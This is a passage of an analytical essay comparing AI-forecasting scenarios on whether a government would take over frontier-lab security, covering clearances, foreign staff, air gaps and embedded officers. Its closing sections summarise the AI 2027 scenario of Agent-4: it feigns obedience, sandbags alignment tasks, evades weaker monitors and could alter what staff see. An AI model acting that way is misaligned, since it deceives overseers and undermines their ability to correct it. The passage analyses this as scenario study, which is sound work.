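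This is consistent with *AI 2027*, in which the same team predicted clearances and wiretaps but did not recommend them. Secrecy is also more valuable in a race, where a leaked method helps a rival catch up, than under a deal that limits both sides. Under such a deal, a leak mostly helps hidden projects, which worry the team less than bad regulation does.

The team expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the idea. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, explains why in *Total research transparency would be nice*. The government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the US would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher likes the plan but expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, in which companies would keep their methods secret from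 one another. The government would still have to decide how much to help protect them.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed that only people with security clearances be allowed to learn about advanced AI methods, and that Chinese officials work permanently in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. The aim was to slow research everywhere, since scientists who can't share ideas make fewer discoveries. Another commenter objected that both governments would then know about any dangerous new method and could secretly use it.

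### How much the texts have in common

| Text | Who runs lab security | What makes the state act | Main measures | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Labs at first, then intelligence agencies | Officials realize what AGI is worth | Clearances, SCIFs, siloing, air-gapped datacenters | Late 2026 to 2028 |
| AI 2027 | OpenBrain, joined by military and intelligence staff | A briefing on Agent-2, then its theft | Clearances, wiretaps, fewer connections | February to October 2027 |
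| Harris and Harris | Labs and government, in a form still to be decided | Sudden recognition of the danger | SL5, trusted supply chains, tests by former special forces | At once, for training in 2026–2028 |
| *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | Companies | Nothing does by 2029 | Company security and provably correct software | Software proofs by 2028 |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Not specified | Advance preparation for AGI | Authorization before development, arms control | At once, for AGI within five years |
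| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | States set protection against rogue groups | A rival's bid for dominance | Threat of sabotage, protected weights | No fixed date |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Companies, under US and Chinese auditors | Repeated alarms about new models | Protected weights, published methods | Late 2020s onward |

The texts that call for or predict strong state security share many of their sources. Harris and Harris credit Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a national project into the mainstream, and they cite the congressional commission that called for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024. Like Dean, they take their highest security standard from a RAND report, which Aschenbrenner also recommends. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a paper on government-led development, also relies on RAND and the commission. When these writers agree about what it takes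 to stop a determined state, they are largely repeating one group of experts.

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises also both cite the Google engineer, the break-ins at Microsoft and the FBI director's comparison of Chinese hacking with everyone else's. Because the field is small, the security experts Kokotajlo cites may include some of the Harrises' lab insiders. Both groups are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell.

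Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite *AI 2027* and earlier work by the Harrises in their 2026 report. But the Ottawa exercise took place before *AI 2027* came out, so the published story can't have influenced what the participants said that day.

Harris and Harris's datacenter visit provides new evidence, and RAND's interviews are independent of the stories that draw on them. Both support the claim that labs could not defend themselves against a determined state, but neither shows that the US government would respond by taking over. Laine imagined equally rapid progress, with something close to AGI by 2027, but no takeover, so short timelines alone don't imply one.

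Officials also read these stories. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. If the government later adopts measures from the story, that may be partly because the story influenced the people who made the decision.

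## What moves a government from indifference to control in these stories?

In the scenarios that end with a government taking over an AI lab's security, the same five events mostly explain why officials change their minds about AI. Officials see an AI do something frightening, conclude that it could decide a war, and learn that a rival has stolen it or has spies in the lab. They then stop trusting the company to protect it, and finally find an instrument, such as a contract, that lets them take charge.

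The table shows how these events appear in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and in *AI 2027*.

| Event | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A frightening capability | AI helps novices make biological weapons, hacks critical systems, or does "something else entirely" | A briefing on Agent-2's hacking skill |
| Belief that it could decide a war | A consensus among scientists, executives and officials | The Defense Department sees a critical advantage in cyberwarfare |
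| A theft or infiltration comes to light | "Fairly likely" to be a major factor | China steals Agent-2 |
| Loss of trust in private security | Officials see that no startup can resist an all-out Chinese effort | Military and intelligence staff join the security team |
| An instrument of control | Defense contracts, and trillions of dollars from Congress | A contract that OpenBrain has already signed |

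### One late shift or several small ones

Aschenbrenner expects the government to do little for years and then move very fast. Each new model makes AGI harder to dismiss. In 2024 he predicted that AI would bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2025 or 2026, and that AI agents would widely automate software engineering and other office work by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, a consensus forms as this happens, and one or more terrifying demonstrations make AGI's military importance clear. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.

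He is certain that the government will take over and unsure only about when. If officials don't take AI seriously until it is already automating AI research, they will be too late to protect the secrets and weights. He would prefer them to act a couple of years earlier, so that there is time for a crash program in security.

In *AI 2027*, officials respond to one event at a time and are slow to see how much has changed. While AI only doubles or triples the speed of research, they can think of it as a set of good personal assistants. By August 2027 the speedup is 25-fold and they can no longer ignore it, though they still find superintelligence hard to take seriously.

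China's theft explains the February measures, but the Oversight Committee in October has other causes. Officials fear that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. They also worry that OpenBrain has become too powerful and that its aims may differ from the country's. The public is angry too. In July, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve, and 20% name AI as the country's most important problem by October. The President is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he wonders whether the AIs are doing the same.

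These worries would give a government reason to take control of a lab even if no spy had ever infiltrated it. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that the head of a private lab with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he expects officials to find this as unacceptable as Elon Musk commanding the nuclear arsenal.

Government control is easier to believe if it comes from a series of small steps than from one large decision. The President in *AI 2027* approves contract terms in February, extra staff after the theft, and so on, without ever having to commit to a national AGI project. He could have refused one of these and still agreed to a later one. The weakness of this path is that a government can stop at any point. An administration might add security requirements to a contract, consider the matter settled, and never get as far as clearances.

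### Do officials know, and do they care?

Officials have to know about a capability before they can fear it. OpenBrain briefs them voluntarily, but a lab with several close competitors would have more reason to play down its results. Even an honest briefing can fail, as Anthropic's does in Laine's story. Public products are an imperfect guide to what a lab has built, since a company may keep its best model for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

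Aschenbrenner's version depends less on what companies choose to disclose, because anyone can see huge revenues, automated office jobs or a serious attack. Officials would therefore quite likely notice powerful AI eventually. They would be less likely to notice before a spy had stolen it, because a lab's staff and anyone spying on them see a new model months before the public does.

Officials must also decide that the technology could win or lose a war. In *AI 2027*, defense officials reach this conclusion because of Agent-2's hacking skill. Aschenbrenner makes much larger claims. He writes that a lead of months could be decisive, that superintelligence will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that swarms of stealthy drones might destroy the American nuclear deterrent in a first strike. Officials would have to accept these claims as forecasts, because no demonstration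 of a 2027 model could prove them.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that governments would readily take control. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he argues that ordinary progress in general-purpose AI has far more economic than military value. A commercial agent needs to be only somewhat secure and reliable, while a military system must meet much higher standards. He points out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described AI's immediate value in terms of data analysis. Leicht's argument is good for conventional weapons but poor for hacking, because an attacker whose program fails nine times in ten can run it again. AI could therefore become a serious cyberweapon long before anyone would trust it with a missile.

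A government that believed AI would be decisive might still not respond by guarding its labs and racing ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the two assumptions that usually justify a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. It argues that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because a rival facing such an advantage might go to war to prevent it. It also argues that racing makes people more likely to lose control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy. Officials who followed this reasoning would seek an agreement with China. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats consider a treaty in August, but the White House prefers to extend its lead and China's overtures fail.

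### Does anyone notice the theft?

A theft changes policy only if somebody detects it, identifies the thief and tells the government. *AI 2027* gives two accounts of the detection that are hard to reconcile. In the main story, Agent-1's traffic monitoring catches the transfer. In a more technical box, the attackers either fool the live monitoring or switch it off. The accounts could both be true if Agent-1 found the evidence slightly later, in traffic logs. If it had found nothing, China would have had Agent-2 and the White House would have had no reason to send its own people into OpenBrain that month.

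The thieves also send the weights through several channels to hide their destination. The White House still identifies the culprit because the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable". But such signs would show only that some state was responsible, and Russia was trying to steal the same model at the time. American intelligence would need other evidence, perhaps from a source inside China, to justify the cyberattacks on DeepCent that the President orders in retaliation.

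Participants in Dean's second poll gave a 47% chance that the government would learn of a theft within a month, and a 33% chance that it would achieve SL5 within six months of learning. Multiplying these gives a roughly 16% chance of both, although the two questions don't describe exactly the same theft. This understates the chance that the government would try, because the second question asks whether it would also succeed within six months. Still, the participants evidently thought that even a major theft could easily fail to produce a rapid lockdown.

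Spies who steal algorithmic secrets are harder to catch than thieves who copy weights. In *AI 2027*, spies steal these secrets for years without provoking any government action. Aschenbrenner calls the discovery of Chinese infiltration inevitable but doesn't explain who will discover it. The lab has reasons to keep quiet, since an admission would embarrass it and might bring in officials its managers want to keep out.

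Officials who learn of a theft may decide to punish the thief and leave the victim in charge of its own security. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures. That November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent AI progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommended sharing information about threats and imposing costs on illicit extraction.

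### The advisers who want to be left alone

Aschenbrenner's single project can't begin until opponents of nationalization lose the argument. In *AI 2027*, the President's advisers oppose it, warning against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs". They win, and the government still gets most of what it wants without nationalizing OpenBrain.

Leicht argues these advisers' position more fully. Customers and investors already pay for better AI, whereas nobody would have built an atomic bomb without government money and direction. A state takeover would make investors' returns uncertain, so they might stop paying. Competition among American labs also pushes them to improve. Leicht finds it striking that China is quickly catching up in many technologies that the US military controls, while the US still seemed to be ahead in AI, which the military does not control. State control might improve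 security, but he isn't convinced that this would be worth the disruption.

He also thinks the politics are unfavorable. Control would be expensive, and the part of President Trump's coalition that cares most about AI wants the government to spend less and stay out of the technology industry. Some of those people would have benefited from a proposed government cryptocurrency reserve, but resistance within the coalition still led the administration to scale it back.

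These arguments are strong against nationalization but weaker against the cheaper measures. Background checks and a few intelligence officers in a lab would cost the Treasury almost nothing and scare off few investors. The industry might not unite against them, either. Leicht points out that a leading developer could gain from close ties with the security services, because a new competitor would struggle to build the same relationship or meet the same standards.

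*The AI guys meet national security*, an essay published in June 2024, the week after Aschenbrenner's, makes a broader political objection. Some people expect a technological singularity, when AI progress becomes too fast for society to remain recognizable. The essay accuses Aschenbrenner of also imagining a "political singularity", when permits, environmental approval, antitrust concerns and the country's polarized politics suddenly stop mattering, and argues that this is just as fantastical.

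The objection is strongest against the parts of The Project that need many people's consent: trillions of dollars from Congress, a merger of competing companies, and a huge buildout of power plants and datacenters. It is weaker against a president amending a defense contract. Aschenbrenner could also reply that ordinary politics sometimes does stop in an emergency, and he gives two historical examples.

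### Covid in March 2020

Aschenbrenner recalls despairing in late February 2020, when Covid infections were growing exponentially and almost nobody took them seriously. He writes that the mayor of New York was dismissing fears of the virus as racism and encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of GDP. He calls the response "late, crude, blunt" and expects the same with AI. He also forecasts that the soaring value of AI companies will make many people take AI seriously, as the stock market crash did with Covid.

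The Covid response shows that a divided government can act within weeks once it is frightened. The Senate passed the main relief bill by 96 votes to 0. But by then officials could count the deaths in American hospitals. A model that might automate AI research next year produces no comparable evidence. Rising share prices are an especially weak substitute because they make people richer, which gives them a reason to leave the companies alone.

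The pandemic also gives little support to the prediction that the state would take control. Governors closed businesses and Congress sent out money, but for vaccines the federal government mostly paid private companies to do the work. Most of the emergency rules later ended. A government that responded to AI as it did to Covid might spend heavily on datacenters without putting officers on the labs' security teams.

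### From Einstein's letter to the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is a closer match, since work on it became a secret military project. In Aschenbrenner's account, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that a bomb might be possible well before most of his colleagues, who mocked him when he begged them to keep their results secret. In 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but little happened. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were essential, waited months for $6,000 (about $135,000 today). Szilard believed that the government's slowness delayed the project by at least a year.

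According to Aschenbrenner, the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale US effort began only in December 1941, about 28 months after Einstein signed the first warning letter in August 1939.

This history supports Aschenbrenner's claim that scientific consensus can change a government's mind, though perhaps long after the first warnings. It also suggests that a government can change its mind without spies being exposed. The Americans started the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first and because experts had come to believe that one could be built, not because someone had stolen their work.

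The circumstances were very different, though. Europe had been at war for two years, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in the same month that the full effort began. No American company had an atomic bomb business, so the government did not have to take anything away from an owner. The physicists were asking for the government's money and attention, whereas AI companies have plenty of money and many of their leaders would resist official control.

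Covid and the atomic bomb also don't show how often governments act, because Aschenbrenner chose cases in which the US eventually acted on a huge scale. Leicht names technologies that became vital to national power without such a response, including personal computers, mobile phones and the internet. The government buys and uses them all, but private companies still provide most of them. AI might be more dangerous than any of these, but someone in 2024 who looked only at Covid and the bomb would have overestimated the chance of a government takeover.

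### How likely is the whole chain?

Each of the five events may seem likely on its own, but the probability that all of them happen can be much lower. The figures below are illustrative and not anyone's forecast. They assume that each event has an 80% chance of happening if all the events above it have happened.

| Event (illustrative figures) | Chance, given the events above it | Chance of getting this far |
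|---|---|---|
| Officials see a frightening capability | 80% | 80% |
| They think it could decide a war | 80% | 64% |
| They learn of a theft or infiltration | 80% | 51% |
| They judge private security inadequate | 80% | 41% |
| They find and use an instrument of control | 80% | 33% |

A reader who found every step convincing might think the ending was likely, although in this example it has only a one-in-three chance. The chance that the whole chain happens rises to 59% if each event is 90% likely and falls to 17% if each is 70% likely.

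Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one takes the earlier events into account. People often estimate each event separately and then multiply, which can give far too low a figure. Officials who have watched an AI hack a power grid are more likely both to think it decisive and to distrust the company that built it. If each of the five events had an 80% chance on its own, and they tended strongly to occur together, the chance of all five could be as high as 80%.

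A single strong shock could also have the same effect as several smaller events. Imagine that hackers use a model stolen from an American lab to cut off electricity in several states, and investigators trace the attack to the stolen weights. Officials would learn in a day that the model was dangerous, that it had military uses, that someone had stolen it, and that the lab had failed to protect it. They would then need only a means of taking control. Suppose a shock of this kind has a 30% chance of happening and leads to control 80% of the time, and that the chance of control remains 33% without it. The overall chance of control is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.33, or about 47%.

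Government control could also come about by routes other than the five events. In *AI 2027*, the government adds security requirements before the theft, and its reasons for acting in October have little to do with spies. Each additional route makes some form of control more likely, but reduces the chance that it happens the way a particular story describes.

Leicht accepts that an external shock could easily outweigh the commercial and political barriers he lists. He and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree mainly about how likely a shock is before AI becomes extremely powerful, and about how much officials would do without one. Neither gives a probability for such a shock.

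### A commission proposes a race

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for something like The Project. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted to approve, made 32 recommendations, the first of which was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, and ThePrint describes the commission as known for hawkish proposals.

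The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacenter companies. It also wanted Congress to direct the defense secretary to give items in the AI industry a DX rating, the same priority status that OpenBrain's first Pentagon contract has in *AI 2027*. The recommendation includes nothing about clearances, spies or any other aspect of lab security.

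The omission of security is odd in a proposal named after one of the most secretive projects in history. If the labs are as easy to steal from as Aschenbrenner believes, a program that funded them without protecting them would mainly give Chinese spies more to steal. But it would also give the government a contract with every leading lab, and officials could later add security terms to those contracts. On this path, the government would gain a means of control before it imposed any security requirements, and it would do so to beat China rather than in response to an alarming event.

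Commissioner Michael Kuiken confirmed this reading in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He also argued that the US should assume China might surprise it at any time, rather than rely on the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

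A government that assumes its rival is ahead can justify a race whatever the rival is doing, although intelligence agencies do miss things and DeepSeek's progress had just surprised many Americans. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, but American possession doesn't help if nobody can control AGI.

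The commission's definition of AGI would also make it hard to know when the race was over. AGI must be as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain, and must also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equaled the best humans would meet the first requirement but not the second.

The recommendation is good evidence that people close to Congress were taking AGI seriously by late 2024. It is much weaker evidence of what the government would do, because the commission can only advise. Axios spoke to commission members in February 2025 and reported that neither the administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much, and that Congress was busy with the budget.

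### False alarms

A government's move from indifference to control depends on what officials believe, and they could be wrong. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 depends on four "leaps of faith". Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, although it failed at many things students do easily. He also assumes that language models can reason, that a shortage of good training data won't limit them, and that researchers will stop them from making things up. Kannegieter thinks solving these problems will need new methods and more time, but he does not call any of them unsolvable.

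Much of his technical evidence is now out of date. In July 2024, for example, the best AI score on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, was 43%, compared with a human average of 84%. He took this as a sign that models could not reason beyond their training data. OpenAI released o1 two months later, and AI systems have since solved many new problems that plainly require reasoning. His article is no longer a good argument that AGI must be far away.

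Kannegieter's argument about policy has held up better. Leaders who think the nation's survival depends on winning a race within three years can justify almost anything. He recalls the damage that exaggerated fears of communism did during the Cold War, from ruined careers at home to the Vietnam War. He fears that governments in a hurry would nationalize labs, restrict foreign researchers or ban some large models, and so obstruct the research that might make AI safe. An extra decade would leave time to develop better safety methods and build trust between countries.

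Aschenbrenner could answer that waiting is also dangerous. Officials who believe in AGI too early waste money and frighten their rivals, but if they believe too late, they may lose the model. Both risks favor measures that a government could later undo and that would be useful whether or not AGI is near. Better protection against hackers probably qualifies, since labs have valuable secrets even if AGI is decades away, but merging every American lab into one project does not.

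### Do the predictions help to cause the race?

In international relations, *securitization* is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival. Someone with authority declares the threat, an audience accepts it, and measures that would normally be unthinkable become acceptable. Real dangers make this easier, but people still have to be persuaded. On this view, a confident forecast that the national security state will take over AI is also an attempt to persuade.

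Leicht explains how such a forecast could become self-fulfilling. Influential people announce that AI is about to become a national security matter. Policy groups want to be ready, so they rewrite their proposals in security terms, and funding follows. Officials then hear about little else and stop asking whether state control is a good idea. Leicht complains that much of the debate in early 2025 had already moved from whether the state should take control to how.

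He also lists who might benefit: a leading AI company could shut out new competitors, a defense contractor could win lasting business, and safety advocates might find it easier to get Republicans to support controls on a military technology than on a commercial one. Kannegieter adds that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his own forecast. Others have criticized the style of the debate. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world, and Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls such prophecies "a strategy for power".

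Aschenbrenner anticipates part of this criticism by saying that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that The Project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. He writes that most of his friends in San Francisco had never considered the idea but found it obvious once they did. This reply doesn't answer Leicht's point, because a prediction can also influence what happens. It is also hard to accept from someone who calls The Project the only sane option and wants it to start early.

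Forecasters' interests don't show that their forecast is false, however, and people who oppose state control have interests too. A lab free of officials can hire whom it likes and move faster. Leicht himself admits that he may be wrong about how important AI is for national security.

There is some evidence that the stories influenced officials, though nobody has shown how much they changed what officials did. The commission proposed its Manhattan Project in the same year that Aschenbrenner published his essays, and the Harrises credit him with making the idea mainstream. But the commission had studied Chinese competition for more than two decades and might well have reached the same conclusion without him.

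A published forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If labs read *AI 2027* and protect their weights in time, China may never steal a model like Agent-2, and the government will have less reason to send in its own staff. A reader could easily take *AI 2027* as a warning against both the theft and the wiretaps. Aschenbrenner's essays can't easily be read that way, because they present the race with China as one the US must win.

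Secrecy makes a mistaken race harder to stop. In the late 1950s, American politicians and defense officials warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and the US built up its arsenal to close it. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the US had dozens. Leicht points out that once AI development is secret, a government can dismiss outside experts by saying they don't know what the real systems can do. If officials took control of the labs because of a false alarm, the people best placed to correct them might no longer have access to the evidence.

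## Could the depicted measures work, and whom do they shut out?

The measures in AI 2027 and Situational Awareness raise the questions of whether a government could carry them out and who could still check the lab's work afterwards. Rules that keep spies out of an AI lab can also keep out people who might notice its mistakes.

### Clearances in two months

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff have two months to get security clearances, and most succeed. Real contractors wait much longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported these average waits in September 2026 for first-time applicants at defense contractors.

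| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Background investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision by officials | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Intelligence agencies take nine to twelve months on average to hire and clear a recruit, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies missed their time goals for nearly every stage of clearance.

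Investigation times vary widely. The investigation for a Top Secret clearance took an average of 60 days in mid-2026, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The average for all contractors was 97 days. The two figures cover somewhat different applicants, but if they were comparable, the slowest tenth would have taken about 430 days on average. AI researchers would probably be in that tenth more often than other applicants, because many have relatives, degrees and former employers abroad.

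Officials could still vet OpenBrain's employees first. The company had about 3,000 employees at the start of 2026, and the main vetting agency had more than 152,000 investigations pending in the middle of that year, so vetting all of them would add only about 2% to the agency's caseload. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* describes the agency's investigations in early 2026 as the quickest in over a decade. AI may speed them up further. In DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, an official describes software that makes many tiny decisions and passes the result to a person.

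Officials can also let people start work before their investigation is finished, after a preliminary decision based on their forms, fingerprints and the most informative records. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data.

Two months is therefore believable for a company that matters to the President. But a hurried check works best against people with obvious problems, and a well-prepared spy will have nothing suspicious on their forms. In AI 2027, one spy does keep access after the clearances.

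### Researchers from abroad

Faster clearance processing doesn't help people who are ineligible. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, although officials can give a foreigner with rare skills limited access to some secret material. In AI 2027, "some non-Americans" lose their jobs or their access. At a real lab in 2026, the number affected could be much larger.

Labs don't appear to publish their employees' citizenship, so the best evidence is indirect. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Of these, 57% took their first degree in China and 13% in the US. Most of those with Chinese first degrees work in China, so these shares don't describe American labs, but the study's other figures allow a rough estimate. About 34% of all the authors work in the US, including 89%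 of those with American first degrees. That group therefore makes up about a third of the authors working in the US (13% × 89% ÷ 34%). People with Chinese first degrees would make up about half if everyone in that group who left China had gone to the US.

These figures measure education, and many people who studied abroad have since become citizens. They also include academics who would never need a clearance. Even so, a strict citizenship rule would probably remove a large part of a lab's research staff. OpenBrain can absorb the loss in May 2027 because AI already does much of its research. If a government imposed the rule a year or two earlier, as Aschenbrenner would like, labs would lose people they still needed, and some of those people might take what they knew to a foreign competitor.

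Supporters of strict rules can point to the FBI's arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI in October 2026, on suspicion of planting a recording device in the company's headquarters. The engineer, who had lived in the US for more than a decade, has pleaded not guilty. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan et al., 2026) describes the fierce debate that followed over the industry's foreign staff. Six months earlier, Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, had called such workers a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster path to citizenship for them, which would also make more of them eligible for clearances.

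*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes judging the risk each person poses instead of excluding foreigners. This is fairer and would keep more of the talent, but it can't remove every danger, because an honest researcher may have parents in China whom the authorities could threaten at any time.

A lab can reduce the problem by requiring clearances for fewer jobs. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo, RAND's lead author, explains that most work at a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights of its best model. SL5's harshest rules would therefore apply to small groups, and most employees would never work in a SCIF. This helps less with algorithmic secrets, which researchers have to know to do their jobs. Moving those researchers to a remote site would also be hard. The policy analyst Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top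 engineers ordered to rural North Dakota would leave to work at a startup.

### Air gaps and paying customers

A model sold over the internet can't be air-gapped, and even the narrow channel that carries customers' questions and the model's answers can leak. According to AI Frontiers, researchers have recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Nevo says that after decades of trial and error, engineers know a computer can use an encryption key 100 million times without revealing it, but they have no comparable assurance about model weights.

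A lab can avoid part of the conflict by keeping its best model to itself. OpenBrain, for example, keeps Agent-3 for its own research and sells only Agent-3-mini. Air-gapping the research computers would then not interrupt sales, though the lab would give up the revenue from selling the better model. Agent-3-mini's weights still need protection because terrorists could misuse them, and they sit in datacenters that the public reaches online.

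Training across several datacenters causes a different problem. In March 2027, three of OpenBrain's datacenters run copies of Agent-2 that produce training data, and two others use the data to update the weights. The company has to send the new weights to the first three every day. The file is about three terabytes, so each of the three must receive about 35 megabytes a second all day. A thief could use a connection that fast to copy the model out in a day, so any speed limit low enough to protect the weights would also prevent this kind of training.

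OpenBrain could still separate all five sites from the internet and connect them through private, encrypted lines. Governments run classified networks across many sites this way. A thief would then have to obtain the encryption keys or get inside one of the sites. This form of air gap is workable but weaker than a single sealed building, because each extra site adds equipment and staff to watch.

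An air gap also makes it harder to switch a model off. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers how to make a government-run project safer, without endorsing one. She points out that isolation rules out a remote shutdown device, so a president who wanted to stop a training run would have to go through someone inside. She suggests that senior staff take turns in this role, and that whoever holds it should not interact with the model, in case it persuades them to keep it running.

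### Officers from a government that also leaks

Serving officers would bring OpenBrain classified knowledge of how states attack, and access to investigators with legal powers that no company has. But the agencies that employ them have also lost important secrets. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the records of some 22 million people. The theft later exposed CIA officers working as diplomats. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish writes that the thieves also got many fingerprints, and that the US had to withdraw CIA officers from several countries.

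That theft shows a risk in giving lab staff clearances. If a foreign state stole their application forms, it would learn which few hundred people knew the lab's secrets and how it might blackmail them.

Ladish also describes how China stole plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. The attackers broke into less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others. Officers inside OpenBrain would not stop a similar attack on a supplier of its chips or software, so the government would have to set rules for the suppliers too, as Harris and Harris argue.

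Agencies can learn from their failures. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA files in 2013, the agency began to treat every employee as a possible risk. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers that it monitored extensively for unusual behavior. The NSA also required two authorized people to approve risky tasks and carried out independent audits. These rules would make sense for a lab, but even the NSA, with its long experience of handling secrets, adopted them only after the leak.

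The government's failures also don't show that companies would do better alone. Ladish describes how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some apparently teenagers, stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from Nvidia, mostly by tricking people. State attackers have far more skill and patience than Lapsus$.

The government may also lack the staff for these measures. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September 2026 as it rebuilt after staff cuts the year before, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). AI 2027 puts ten CISA officials among the people who know about Agent-2. The agency could easily find ten people, but protecting several labs and their suppliers would take many more.

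Labs are meanwhile hiring the same kind of expert. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Some companies pay former intelligence officers $500,000. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

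A former officer knows how spies work but can't order a wiretap, normally loses access to new intelligence, and works for the company. A serving officer could warn the lab about a current Chinese operation and tell the government about a weakness that managers wanted to hide. Ladish favors a partnership between government and industry, which would draw on the engineers' understanding of the company's systems while officers supply intelligence and test the defenses.

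### A guard that the safety team distrusts

By September 2027, OpenBrain has put Agent-4, its most powerful model, in charge of its defenses because it fears Chinese theft. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 if it keeps appearing obedient. Guards, air gaps and limits on outgoing data can't stop this plan, since nothing has to leave the building.

Part of the safety team's evidence is that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do badly on purpose. Tools that measure activity inside the model also indicate that it thinks about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. None of this is proof, and managers don't act on the team's advice to go back to Agent-3.

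OpenBrain's checks on Agent-4 are less independent than they look. The NSA's two-person rule works because two employees are unlikely to both be spies. But OpenBrain divides its security work among copies of Agent-4, and if one copy is untrustworthy, the others probably are too.

Older models also monitor Agent-4. According to a footnote, if OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, and the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, it can check about a tenth of Agent-4's processing. That would be enough to catch a long plot if the monitor understood what it saw. With random checks, the chance of missing all of 20 incriminating steps is only 12% (0.9 to the power 20). But Agent-4 thinks in a form that Agent-3 can't follow, and it knows how to look good to Agent-3. According to AI 2027, Agent-4 could probably also take over some of the servers it runs on and change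 what the staff see.

The story in AI 2027 depends on Agent-4 having goals its makers did not intend. That is uncertain, and AI 2027 acknowledges that a real company might put much more effort into catching this. The management mistake is easier to believe, because a company under constant attack has good reason to use its best defender, even if its safety team has doubts. The company could lower the risk by having people, or a weaker model they understand better, approve every change the stronger model makes to the defenses. That would be slower, and the reviewers might still miss a well-hidden flaw.

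### Who can still see the model

In January 2027, 200 OpenBrain employees know what Agent-2 can do. Of these, 140 work on making the models more capable and ten work on alignment, the effort to give the models the right goals. Fifty officials also know, but only five of them come from the AI Safety Institute. Almost everyone else who might question the project depends on these people for information about it.

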